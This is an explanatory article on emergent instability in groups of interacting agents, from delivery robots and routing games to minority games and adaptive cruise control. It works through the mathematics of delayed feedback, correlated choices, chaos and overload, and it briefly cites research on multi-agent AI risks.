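# Emergent instability among capable agents that interact without coordinating structure

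## What weakly structured interaction and instability mean

Emergent instability occurs when a group of agents fails to settle, or fails to return to acceptable behaviour after a disturbance, even though each agent works as intended. It happens in computer networks, power grids and markets, and researchers now look for it among programs built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

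Suppose twenty delivery robots work in a hospital with two parallel corridors. Each robot's planner reads the latest traffic map and picks the faster route. One morning the map shows the main corridor crowded and the side corridor empty. Every planner correctly calculates from that map that the side corridor is faster, so all twenty robots turn into it and jam. The next map shows the main corridor empty, so they all turn back. Testing any one robot alone would reveal no fault.

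*Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) argues that in computing systems where many programs cooperate as peers and no one is "in charge", dysfunctions can emerge from decisions that are each locally reasonable.

### Agents and the structure between them

An agent is a program, person or device that observes something, chooses actions and pursues a goal of its own. Some definitions are narrower. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition of an agent as a software system with autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, tends to reserve the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but says the boundary is not always clear. The wider definition suits the study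 of instability because very simple parts can produce it. Capability, meaning how well a single agent performs when tested alone, is then a separate quantity, and a group can fail whether its agents' capability is high or low.

A coordinating structure is anything that fixes in advance how agents' choices fit together, such as a protocol, assigned roles, a shared plan, binding commitments or an arbiter. In weakly structured interaction, agents have little or no such structure but still affect one another through a shared resource, signal, workspace or open message channel.

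The difference is one of degree. In the robot example, the least structured case is one where the robots share only the corridors, and each learns of the others only through the crowding. A message board on which every robot posts its intended route adds information but doesn't determine which robot takes which route, so twenty robots can read the same twenty posts and all change course at the same moment. Assigning roles removes the jam. Even-numbered robots keep to the main corridor and odd-numbered ones to the side corridor, though this split is somewhat inflexible on days when most deliveries lie along one route. An arbiter, here a controller that admits robots one at a time, can adjust the split to the day's work, but every robot has to wait for the controller and stops when it fails.

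That dependence is one reason designers accept weak structure. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls a single central agent impractical for large systems because of scale, fault tolerance and delay. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025; MAS stands for multi-agent systems) lists smart-grid scheduling, traffic control, supply chains and algorithmic trading among the fields that spread control over many agents. Spreading control makes these systems more robust, but it also produces system-level effects that are hard to predict or verify.

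Structure can also be as slight as a change to each agent's prompt. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), language models contributed to a joint guess and received feedback only on the group's result, so no agent could observe another. Giving each agent a persona, a described character to play, substantially increased the differences between agents. A prompt that invoked theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what others think, increased them further, even though nobody had assigned roles. The paper interprets the theory-of-mind prompt as a control that moves the group from a chaotic regime into a stable one, but this is a theoretical reading of the results, and agents can differ from one another without complementing one another any better.

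A convention helps agents coordinate only if they share it. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, in simulated traffic. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Two copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 scenarios (5%), while the two trained copies failed in 31 (77.5%). The sample is small and the experimenters built the clash into the design, so the figures do not measure how often such failures happen on real roads. But the experiment shows that training each agent to follow a good rule can make the pair much worse at coordinating when the rules conflict.

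### Five kinds of outcome

The first failure in the hospital was oscillation, in which the group swings between states and never settles. A closely related failure, which computer scientists call livelock, occurs when agents keep reacting to one another but make no progress, like two people in a hallway who repeatedly sidestep in the same direction.

An overload is a round or period in which total demand exceeds a shared resource's capacity. The capacity ratio is the capacity C divided by the number N of agents that may ask for the resource. If the side corridor has room for twelve of the twenty robots, its capacity ratio is 12/20, or 0.6. The hospital's oscillation is a series of overloads, but a single overload can also happen by chance in a group with no tendency to oscillate.

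In a cascade, one failure or action makes the next more likely, so a local event spreads. For example, a robot with a flat battery stops at a junction, the queue behind it blocks a second junction, and robots that never needed to pass through the first junction also stop. If twenty robots jam because they all read the same map, that isn't a cascade, because no robot's failure led to another's.

Unresolved conflict arises when agents' goals or claims are incompatible and nothing determines which agent gives way. For example, two robots may meet head-on in a doorway, each needing the other to reverse. If each waits forever for the other to move, the result is a deadlock. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a Fraunhofer FOKUS study, describes a similar experiment by Altmann and colleagues. Two agents in two rooms each had to fetch an item from the other's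 room through a narrow passage. They had no means of interacting, and they often blocked each other in the passage. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* warns that deadlocks and livelocks can occur in large systems even where designers have shown that each agent is safe on its own.

An incoherent joint product is the hardest of the five to notice. Every agent finishes its part without blocking the others, but the parts do not fit together. For example, three robots bring surgical trays to the theatre and none brings the instruments. Programs that write software together can fail in the same way when each module passes its own tests but two modules assume different units of measurement.

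Many bad outcomes are stable. Members of a price cartel return to the high price after a disturbance, and buyers are harmed because the sellers coordinate too well. Adding coordinating structure among the sellers would make the harm worse. Hammond and colleagues accordingly treat collusion as a separate failure mode, and Darius and colleagues classify tacit collusion under coalition building. Darius and colleagues also describe "limit risks", in which a system converges on an undesirable course and its own dynamics keep it there. They include herding, the convergence of different agents on one harmful pattern of behaviour, in this category. But herding is not always stable. In the hospital example, twenty robots that follow the same map converge on one corridor and then on the other.

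### Equilibrium and feedback

An equilibrium is a state in which no agent would do better by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. For example, twenty robots split evenly between two equal corridors are in equilibrium, since a robot that switched would become the eleventh in its new corridor. A group may have several equilibria, as when drivers can all keep left or all keep right. Those two are incompatible, which is why the driving models failed.

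A group of agents may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Hammond and colleagues call the notion of equilibrium "static" and recommend that researchers treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change over time. These quantities are the agents' actions, the state of their surroundings and, if the agents learn, their strategies. A single agent that uses Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, will arrive at the best policy under modest conditions, but several agents with partly conflicting interests can go round in cycles. Hammond and colleagues also cite work by Paes Leme and colleagues on automated bidders in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. It is best to bid one's true value in such an auction, yet the bidders' adjustments can be unstable and never converge on those values.

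Whether a system is stable depends largely on feedback, which occurs when the system's output returns as part of its input. Negative feedback counteracts a deviation, as when a thermostat switches the heating off in a warm room. Positive feedback adds to the deviation, as when falling prices prompt sales that lower prices further. Hammond and colleagues' main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They add that later studies cleared high-frequency trading programs of causing the crash, but not of contributing to it.

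Negative feedback can also produce instability. In the hospital, the feedback is negative because crowding drives robots away. Suppose the main corridor holds twelve robots and the side corridor eight, so two robots should move. If each of the twelve switches with a chance of one in six, two move on average and the corridors come roughly into balance. If all twelve switch, the split becomes zero and twenty, a larger imbalance than before and in the opposite direction. The feedback is negative in both cases, but the second has a higher gain, which is how strongly an agent changes its action in response to a given change in what it observes.

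The scheme that Darius and colleagues take from Fromm's 2005 classification of emergence leaves out gain. In that scheme, a loop between a system and its parts is stable when both reinforcing and inhibiting information flow through it, and unstable when only one kind does. This fits their unstable example, a nuclear chain reaction. But a thermostat provides only inhibiting feedback and usually holds the temperature steady, while the same kind of feedback sends the robots from one corridor to the other. Predicting a loop's behaviour requires knowing its gain and delay as well as its sign.

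### Where the idea comes from

The study of such groups predates language models. In the 1980s programs started to share work across networks of computers, and *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (Huberman and Hogg, 1988) analysed these networks as populations that compete for resources. The chapter appeared in Huberman's collection *The Ecology of Computation* (1988), which used ecology, game theory and market mechanisms to understand systems that had come to resemble "social and biological organizations". Models in this line of work oscillated or became chaotic when the agents relied on outdated information. *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) extended this work to ordinary software and predicted more unwanted emergent behaviour as systems became more complex, interconnected and geographically spread out.

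Hammond and colleagues applied it to advanced AI. They distinguish three failure modes by what the agents want and what their designers intend: miscoordination (the agents share a goal and still fail), conflict (their goals differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none) and collusion (they cooperate where they should compete). Destabilising dynamics is one of seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Their report includes feedback loops and cycles under that heading, which the hospital case already contains, and three further phenomena. Chaos is extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, which makes prediction fail. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the whole system's behaviour after a small external change, such as the arrival of new agents. Distributional shift occurs when an agent meets conditions unlike those of its training,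 often because other agents have adapted.

The category is therefore narrower than instability as defined here. It clearly includes oscillation, but the spread of errors falls under another factor, network effects, and open conflict is a failure mode. Hammond and colleagues also state that the evidence behind the category is limited. Theory and experiment had mostly dealt with small abstract games and simple learning programs. In some of those games, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents rises, but the researchers knew of no case of it in the frontier AI systems of early 2025.

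Darius and colleagues sort 17 risks into seven categories, from communication failures to agents leaving a system they have come to distrust. They drew the risks from published studies and from two imagined scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare administration run partly by AI agents, and did not estimate how often each risk occurs. One risk, "lack of system-level safety", is that a system may behave harmfully even though each of its agents is safe individually. As support, they cite experiments in which Erisken and colleagues could not predict the behaviour of a group of language models from a linear combination of the models' separate results. There is still no theory that makes such predictions. The survey *Networked AI* (2026) lists the relationship between local adaptation and global behaviour among the unsolved problems.

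### Correlation between choices

Hammond and colleagues observe that instability can come from synchronisation, when agents receive the same or closely related signals and follow similar strategies. They add that the problem might get worse if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents. Even slight similarity between agents can have a large effect, as a short formula shows.

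Let N agents each make a choice that one can express as a number, and let each choice have variance s², the usual measure of how far a quantity scatters around its mean. Let r be the mean correlation between pairs of agents, that is, the degree to which their choices move together; r = 0 means that the choices are unrelated on average. The variance of the group's average choice is then

(1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

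The variance of the sum of the choices consists of N terms of s², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair of different agents. The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by N², which rearranges to the formula.

With 100 agents and r = 0, the variance of the average is 0.01s², because individual deviations cancel almost entirely. With r = 0.1, a correlation that an observer of any two agents would hardly notice, the variance is 0.009s² + 0.1s² = 0.109s². This is nearly eleven times as much, and about the same as for nine independent agents. Adding more agents barely reduces it, because only the first term shrinks as N grows. With 1,000 agents, the variance is still about 0.101s².

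If 100 robots each pick one of two corridors with equal chance, s² is 0.25. The number in the side corridor averages 50 whether or not the choices are related. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is 5 robots if the choices are unrelated and between 16 and 17 if r = 0.1. A corridor with room for 60 will seldom overflow if the choices are unrelated, but at r = 0.1 an overflow is well within the normal range of variation.

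Coordinating structure can also make the correlation negative. If a rule sends exactly fifty robots down each corridor and assigns them by lot, each robot's route remains as uncertain as before, but when one robot is assigned to the side corridor, every other robot becomes slightly less likely to go there. The mean correlation is then −1/99, and the formula gives a variance of zero.

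## Overreaction to delayed signals

The hospital robots' oscillation can arise wherever agents share a resource and learn of its state late. By the time they learn the effect of their combined correction, the imbalance has reversed.

### Two resources and old information

In 1989, Jeffrey Kephart, Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman analysed agents with similar preferences that chose between two limited resources, using outdated information about what the others were doing. The group could oscillate or become chaotic, which left every agent worse off. The same oscillations appeared in a more realistic simulation of a future air-traffic system.

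Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, express the basic model as one equation. Let f be the fraction of agents that use the first resource. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, and the average interval between these moments serves as the unit of time. An agent that reconsiders picks the first resource with probability ρ, so the fraction changes at the rate

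df/dt = ρ − f

The probability ρ depends on the difference between the two payoffs, which depend on how many agents use each resource. Agents see each payoff with a random error of standard deviation σ. If σ is small, nearly every agent that reconsiders chooses the resource with the higher payoff, even if the difference is slight. If σ is large, the agents split almost evenly whatever the payoffs are. Agents work out ρ from the value of f at an earlier time, t − τ, so their response is delayed. Without error or delay, the group settles where the two payoffs are equal.

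A short calculation shows how much delay the group can tolerate. Let g be the gain near equilibrium, measured as the fall in ρ for each unit by which f rises. If one extra percentage point of crowding makes an agent two points less likely to choose the resource, g is 2. A small deviation u from equilibrium then follows

du/dt = −u(t) − g·u(t − τ)

If g is no greater than 1, deviations die out however old the information is, because the delayed term can't outweigh the immediate one. If g exceeds 1, they die out only while τ stays below

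arccos(−1/g) / √(g² − 1)

This limit is about 1.2 decision intervals for g = 2 and about 0.17 for g = 10, so agents that react more sharply need much fresher information. The payoffs in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations imply a gain of about 3.4 and a limit of about 0.57 intervals. Nearly all their agents started with information 5 intervals old, and the fraction swung chaotically.

The random error helps stabilise the system. Halving σ roughly doubles the gain, because agents that see payoffs more exactly respond more strongly to small differences. *Beliefs and Cooperation*, which models agents deciding whether to cooperate, similarly reports that long delays destabilised groups of opportunistic agents when uncertainty was low, but that enough added uncertainty stabilised them regardless of the delay. Diversity among the agents also stabilised the groups.

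*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) describes a method of control that relies on diversity among agents. Agents choose among several strategies for using information, and more of them adopt the strategies that earn more. Youssefmir and Huberman tested this with 100 strategies that differed only in the age of the information, from 5 to 45 intervals. At first, 99% of the agents used the shortest delay. As agents switched strategies, the swings faded and the group settled. Agents with different delays respond to different points of a past swing, so their corrections partly cancel.

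The stability result came from equations for an unlimited number of agents. In simulations with 5,000 agents, bursts of instability still occurred. Many different mixes of strategies keep the group stable, so it drifts at random from one mix to another until it reaches one that doesn't. The swings then return until agents switch strategies again. In a smaller test with 2,000 agents and three strategies, faster switching shortened each burst but made bursts more frequent.

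How much harm the swings do depends on how crowding affects the resource. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, simulated 20 customers who chose between two providers. In one version, the providers worked like supermarket checkouts. Customers with current information waited an average of 160 time units for a task to finish. The average was the same when the information was 50 units old, although individual runs varied more, and it rose only to 167 when the information was 100 units old. The delay had little effect on the average wait because an uneven split wastes checkout capacity only when one line is empty.

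In the other version, each provider resembled a cinema with 15 seats of declining quality, so every extra customer got a worse seat. Average quality fell from 9.6 with current information to 9.1 at the shorter delay and 7.6 at the longer one. Klein and colleagues then adapted a technique from Internet routers, in which each provider refused requests at random, more often when it was busy. Average quality at the longer delay returned to 9.6, but the providers refused about two thirds of all requests, and completed requests fell from 331 to 300. *Efficiency through disinformation* describes a similar trade-off. When computer servers refuse clients or misreport their load, the oscillations weaken, but random fluctuations increase and the system adapts less well.

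### The two-road game

Agents can overshoot even when their information is only one round old. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies drivers who know exactly how long each of two roads took in the previous round. These drivers overshoot if they respond strongly enough to those times.

Let N be the total traffic and x the share of it on road one. The delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. In suitable units, it is (1 − b)Nx on road one and bN(1 − x) on road two. The two delays are equal when x = b, so b is the equilibrium share. This split also minimizes the total delay.

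The drivers adjust by multiplicative weights update, a standard learning rule in computer science. After each round, a driver multiplies the probability of taking each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The learning rate ε lies between 0 and 1. Since road one's delay exceeds road two's by N(x − b), the odds of taking road one change by the factor exp(−a(x − b)), where

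a = N·ln(1/(1 − ε))

The share in the next round is therefore

x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b)))

The quantity a combines the amount of traffic with the speed of learning and sets how strongly the crowd reacts to a given imbalance.

To see when the equilibrium is stable, suppose that the share is b + d, with d small. The logarithm of the odds of road one then exceeds its equilibrium value by about d/(b(1 − b)). The update subtracts a·d from that logarithm. If the new deviation is d′, then

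d′/(b(1 − b)) = d/(b(1 − b)) − a·d

and so

d′ = (1 − a·b(1 − b))·d

The factor in front of d is the slope of the rule at equilibrium. Deviations shrink if it lies between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, because a and b(1 − b) are positive, and it stays above −1 only while

a < 2/(b(1 − b))

For two identical roads, b is 0.5, the slope is 1 − a/4 and the limit on a is 8. Suppose 60% of the traffic starts on road one. With a = 4, the slope is zero and road one's next share is 0.501, so one round almost completely corrects the imbalance. With a = 12, the slope is −2, so each round roughly doubles a small deviation and reverses its direction. Road one's share goes from 0.60 to 0.31, 0.81, 0.09, 0.93 and 0.07, then keeps alternating between about 0.93 and 0.07, with nearly all the drivers on the same road in every round.

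This can happen without any driver becoming more impulsive. With two identical roads, traffic is stable until N reaches about 796 at a learning rate of 0.01, or about 7,996 at a rate of 0.001. Slower learning raises the limit, but Chotibut and colleagues show that for any fixed rate, some level of demand destabilises the system. This argument applies when the roads stay the same. If a city added capacity in proportion to traffic, neither the differences in delay nor a would grow with N.

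### When the game becomes chaotic

Chotibut and colleagues use a formal definition of chaos, or extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, called Li–Yorke chaos. It requires an uncountable set of starting points in which the paths from any two points repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate each time. A forecaster who knew the rule exactly but measured the starting share with a tiny error would eventually lose track of the traffic.

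Two identical roads never produce this kind of chaos. For any a above 8, almost every starting share leads to a two-step cycle. If the roads differ (b ≠ 0.5), chaos occurs once a is large enough. For b = 0.7, the equilibrium loses stability at a ≈ 9.5. As a rises further, the traffic repeats every two rounds, then every four, and later stops repeating. The proof relies on a three-step cycle, which exists at large a whenever b differs from 0.5. Known theorems imply that a system of this type with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every other length, and Li–Yorke chaos.

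Chotibut and colleagues extend the instability result to more than two roads, delays that grow faster than in proportion to traffic, drivers who are not all alike, and finite numbers of drivers. In all these cases, the drivers still use multiplicative weights update. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to a broad family of learning rules. An agent using one of these rules chooses the mix of roads that would have given the least delay so far, after adding a penalty for extreme mixes.

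They also found that with one of these rules and b = 0.61, traffic settled at equilibrium from some starting shares and became chaotic from others. The slope cannot be used to rule this out because it describes only small deviations. An engineer could confirm that such a system recovers from every small disturbance and still see a large one cause lasting chaos.

### Averages that settle while the traffic does not

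In both papers, the long-run average share on road one converges to b, even when the traffic is chaotic. An observer with only monthly averages would see a system at equilibrium. One could object that the instability does little harm, since each road carries the right amount of traffic over time.

But drivers spend their time in the traffic of a particular day. Total delay rises with the square of the load, so a crowded day costs more than an empty day saves. If V is the average squared distance between x and b, the average total delay divided by the lowest possible total is

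1 + V/(b(1 − b))

In the example with a = 12, the shares of 0.93 and 0.07 average 0.5, which is the equilibrium. V is about 0.184 and the ratio is 1.74, so drivers lose 74% more time than they would with an even split. As a increases, the ratio approaches 2, the worst possible value for two identical roads.

Economists and computer scientists often judge such games by the "price of anarchy", the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Here that ratio is exactly 1, so selfish choice does no harm at equilibrium. But the measure doesn't cover behavior outside equilibrium, and when a is above 8 the drivers almost never reach equilibrium.

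In this example, a driver who ignored all the news and always took road one would face an average delay of 0.25N, because that road carries half the traffic on average. Drivers who keep adjusting have an average delay of about 0.43N, because at any time most of them are on the crowded road. The advantage of ignoring the news would disappear if everyone stopped adjusting at an even split.

Another objection is that sensible learners reduce their learning rate as they gain experience. Standard guarantees for learning algorithms depend on this, and with a fixed population the system eventually stabilizes. Chotibut and colleagues reply that the guarantees may take hold only after an arbitrarily long chaotic period, and that a slowly growing population can keep the system chaotic forever. Bielawski and colleagues add that people in experiments often use much higher learning rates than the guarantees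 allow. The model is still highly simplified. Its drivers all revise their choices in the same round, whereas many commuters keep to a familiar route for months.

### Games with many moves or many players

The two-road game has a special structure, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. Galla and Farmer (2011) studied this in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* by generating games at random. They gave two players 50 possible moves each, drew the payoff for every pair of moves from a normal distribution, then fixed the payoffs and let the players learn.

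Each player kept a score for every move. At each step, the player reduced the score by a fraction α and added the payoff that the move would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. The probability of choosing a move was proportional to exp(β × score). With a large α, the player forgets past payoffs quickly, and with a large β, small differences in score strongly affect the choice. If payoffs are steady, a score settles at the payoff divided by α, so β/α acts as the player's long-run gain. Economists use this family of rules to describe how people learn in experiments. Multiplicative weights update is the special case in which the player forgets nothing (α = 0).

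The results depended mainly on this ratio and on how far the players' interests conflicted. Strategies tended to settle when memory was short and the game was close to zero-sum, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They tended to cycle or become chaotic when memory was long and the players' payoffs were unrelated. In the most complex cases, a player might use a move often for a while and then almost abandon it, with its probability falling as low as 10⁻⁷².

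This kind of chaos involves many variables at once and looks much like random noise. A player could learn to predict an opponent who follows a simple cycle, but predicting noise-like chaos would require impossible amounts of data. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that some games are unlearnable, whatever method the players use. They also compared their settings with values other researchers had estimated from human players, and concluded that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic range. This comparison is only suggestive, because most of those experiments used games with few moves.

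Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, then increased the number of players. The range of settings in which all players reliably reach one stable outcome shrinks as players join, and appears to vanish as their number goes to infinity. In zero-sum games with two players, chaos appears only in the limit where α/β approaches zero, but with three or more players it appears over a range of values. Players whose interests mostly agree do settle, but on one of many possible outcomes, depending on where they start.

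The claim about large groups is based more on mathematical analysis than on simulation. Even a game in which ten players each choose among ten moves requires a hundred billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate only small games. They used those simulations to check their analysis of games with very many moves. They also limit their conclusion to the type of learning they studied.

Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, looked for causes of instability in the smallest games, with two players and two moves each. They found that lasting cycles or chaos arise when the best responses run in a circle and the players adapt quickly. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so one player always wants to turn their coin over. If the best responses lead to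 a stable pair of moves, fast learners usually reach it.

When two drivers choose between two roads, the outcome is stable if they take different roads, because neither wants to switch. But Chotibut and colleagues note that if both drivers start with the same probabilities of choosing each road, they follow the same rule as the large crowd, up to a change of units. They then make the same correction in every round, so their probabilities never diverge. A small difference between them could let one driver settle on each road. Overshoot in this game therefore depends on how similar the drivers are as well as on how strongly they react.

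Pangallo and colleagues doubt that a clever player would always notice a cycle and end it by exploiting it, because predicting others takes effort and competition between forecasting methods can itself produce complex dynamics. In economic models of markets, chaos can arise when traders switch more readily to whichever forecasting method performs better.

### Large systems of random interactions

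Ecologists had asked a related question decades earlier. Many believed that complex ecosystems were more stable than simple ones. Robert May, a theoretical ecologist, challenged this in a short 1972 paper in *Nature*, *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*

May considered S species near equilibrium. Each species, if the others stayed constant, would return to its normal number at rate 1. Any one species affects any other with probability q, and the strengths of these effects vary randomly around zero with standard deviation v. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

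v·√(S·q) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side exceeds 1. Roughly speaking, each species receives S·q influences of random sign. Random influences partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. The system loses stability when these combined influences outweigh each species' own tendency to recover.

With 100 species and q = 0.1, each species receives about ten influences, and the system is stable only if v is below 0.32. With 1,000 species and the same q, v must be below 0.1. If v is 0.2, the system becomes unstable above 250 species. This can happen without a change in any single interaction, and the model contains no delay.

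The main reply is that real interactions are not random. May pointed out that a system is more likely to be stable if its interactions form separate blocks. In 2012, Stefano Allesina and Si Tang calculated how the limit on v depends on the type of interaction. Many links in a food web join a predator to its prey, and the two effects have opposite signs because more prey support more predators, which then reduce the prey. If every link has this form and the strengths follow a normal distribution, the limit is about 2.75 times as high as for random interactions. For 100 species and q = 0.1, it rises from 0.32 to 0.87. If the two effects in each pair always have the same sign, as when species compete or help each other, the limit falls to 0.19.

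This reply also applies to the random games. Galla and Farmer found learning most stable when one player's gain was the other's loss, another pairing of opposite effects. No engineer draws a group's interactions from a normal distribution. Agents that crowd the same resource harm one another, so they resemble competitors more than predator and prey. Designers can also limit how many others each agent affects. If that number is ten however large the group becomes, S·q stays at ten, and growth alone does not push the system past May's limit.

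### Lines of cars

Instability can also arise when each agent responds to only a single neighbour. In a platoon, a line of vehicles in one lane, each car responds mainly to the car ahead. Engineers call a platoon string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. A platoon can be string unstable even if each car is stable on its own, always returning to its proper distance. If every car enlarges a change of speed by 10%, a slowdown of 2 km/h at the front becomes one of about 5 km/h at the tenth follower and more than 13 km/h at the twentieth.

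Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, offers a direct test. A simple controller aims for a gap that the car would cover in h seconds. It sets the acceleration to k times the error in the gap plus m times the difference between the speed of the car ahead and its own. If the car responds instantly, a line of such cars is string stable when

k·h² + 2·m·h ≥ 2

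Suppose h is 1.5 seconds, k is 0.1 and m is 0.3. The left side is 1.125, so the platoon is unstable, even though each of these cars would return smoothly to its proper gap behind a steady leader. Waves with a period of about half a minute grow by roughly 8% per car, so they more than double over ten cars.

Here, strengthening the reaction by raising m from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the platoon string stable, because each car responds to a change of speed before a large error builds up in the gap. Whether a higher gain helps or hurts stability depends on which signal the agent responds to and how late that signal arrives. Real sensors and engines add delays that the formula leaves out, and these make stability harder to achieve.

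With the original settings, lengthening the gap to about 2.4 seconds also stabilizes the platoon, but it reduces how many cars the lane can carry. Ignoring the length of the cars, the maximum falls from 2,400 cars an hour at gaps of 1.5 seconds to 1,500 at 2.4 seconds.

For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), George Gunter and colleagues tested seven car models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers, over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted a car-following model to each system's behaviour and found all seven string unstable. Biagio Ciuffo and colleagues reported string instability again in 2021, after a European campaign with ten commercial models.

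These tests are closer to everyday use than the games and ecological models because they used products that drivers could buy. They don't show how often the systems cause traffic jams. Most cars on the road at the time had human drivers, who also amplify disturbances, and long unbroken lines of cars under automatic control were rare. The cars in these tests also had no information about traffic further ahead except the movement of the car directly in front. When Vicente Milanés and colleagues added radio links between four production cars in 2014, the linked cars damped disturbances that the factory systems had amplified.

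## Crowding onto a shared resource

The drivers in the two-road game overshoot because they react to the last round's delays. Predicting the next round's delays would not solve the problem if they all used the same forecast, because agents competing for room on a shared resource make a shared forecast false by acting on it.

### The El Farol problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, described 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to a bar. El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, inspired the example. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. The people cannot consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays home if they expect more.

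If all 100 people forecast an attendance of 40, they all go, and if they all forecast 80, nobody goes, so both forecasts are wrong. Better forecasting doesn't help, because a better method stops working once everybody uses it. Arthur concluded that nobody can find the correct method by logic alone, since the right forecast depends on which methods the others use.

He then simulated people who reason by trial and error. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" and "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each agent a random handful. Each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. Regular cycles disappeared because agents that detected a cycle changed their plans, which broke it. The rules in use kept changing, but on average 40% of them predicted more than 60 visitors and 60%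 predicted fewer.

Arthur thought the rules organised themselves into this balance. If most of them predicted a crowd, few agents would come, and the rules that predicted low attendance would gain. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013) reports that later work overturned this explanation. The average of 60 came from the unbiased mix of rules that Arthur had chosen, and other mixes can give a different average. Arthur himself noted that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 agents would always come.

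As on the two roads, attendance can swing widely even when its average is right. A bar that alternates between 40 and 80 visitors averages 60 but is too crowded every other week.

### The minority game

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified El Farol into a game that shows how large the swings are. An odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two groups, and each agent in the smaller group wins a point. This is like El Farol with room for just under half the population. The measure of failure is the standard deviation of the number of agents in one group. When it is smaller, the groups are closer to an even split and more agents win.

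An agent with memory m knows which group won in each of the last m rounds. There are 2^m possible histories of this kind, and a strategy is a table listing which group to join after each one. With m = 3, there are 8 histories and 2^8 = 256 possible strategies. Each agent receives two strategies at random before the game, and in each round it uses the one that would have won more often so far.

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo ran the game with 101 agents and varied the agents' memory. Agents that tossed coins would produce a standard deviation of √101/2, or about 5. Agents with very short memories produced much larger fluctuations. The fluctuations were smallest at a memory of m = 6, where they were below the coin-toss level, and slowly rose back to that level as memory increased further.

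When memory is short, the agents crowd into one group every second time a given history occurs. The first time, they split about evenly. If group A happens to be slightly smaller, every strategy that prescribes A for that history gains a point, and agents that hold such a strategy tend to use it when the history recurs. Each agent has two random strategies, so the chance that at least one prescribes A is three in four. About three quarters of the agents, or 76 of 101, therefore join A and lose. The strategies that prescribe B then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the agents again split about evenly at the third occurrence.

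Savit and colleagues found that the fluctuations, measured as variance per agent, depend almost entirely on the ratio 2^m/N, where m is the agents' memory length, 2^m is the number of possible histories and N is the number of agents. The fluctuations are smallest at a ratio of about 0.5, or near 0.4 according to Chakraborti and colleagues. Far below this ratio, many agents hold strategies that give the same answers, and the swings grow in proportion to N. Above it, the swings grow only with the square root of N. A memory of six suits 101 agents (64/101 is about 0.6) but would produce severe herding among 1,001 agents, which need a memory of about nine.

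Longer memory helps mainly by giving agents more ways to differ, rather than by giving them useful information about the past. Chakraborti and colleagues report that the results keep roughly the same shape if the agents see random numbers in place of the real history.

How strongly agents react matters too, as it did on the two roads. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a version in which agents remember only a running score for each choice. If agents start with the same scores and respond to them too sharply, they herd on random fluctuations. The group does much better if agents that won stay where they are and each agent that lost switches with a probability of about 1/N. Only a few agents then move in each round, and the group soon reaches an almost even split. However, agents must know N to use this rule, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out that this presupposes some initial synchronisation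 or a central authority.

### What coin flips can achieve

Agents can also avoid a shared forecast by choosing at random. Suppose three agents share a resource that can serve one of them per round (N = 3, C = 1). If each requests it with probability C/N = 1/3, demand averages one request per round, which matches capacity.

To count the outcomes, imagine that each agent draws one of three cards, only one of which tells it to make a request. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely results:

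- No agent requests the resource in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them.
- Exactly one agent does in 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.
- Two agents do in 3 × 2 = 6.
- All three do in 1.

Overload occurs in the last two cases, which make up 7 of the 27 results (25.9%). With N = 4, C = 2 and a request probability of 1/2, the same method gives 5 of 16 (31.25%).

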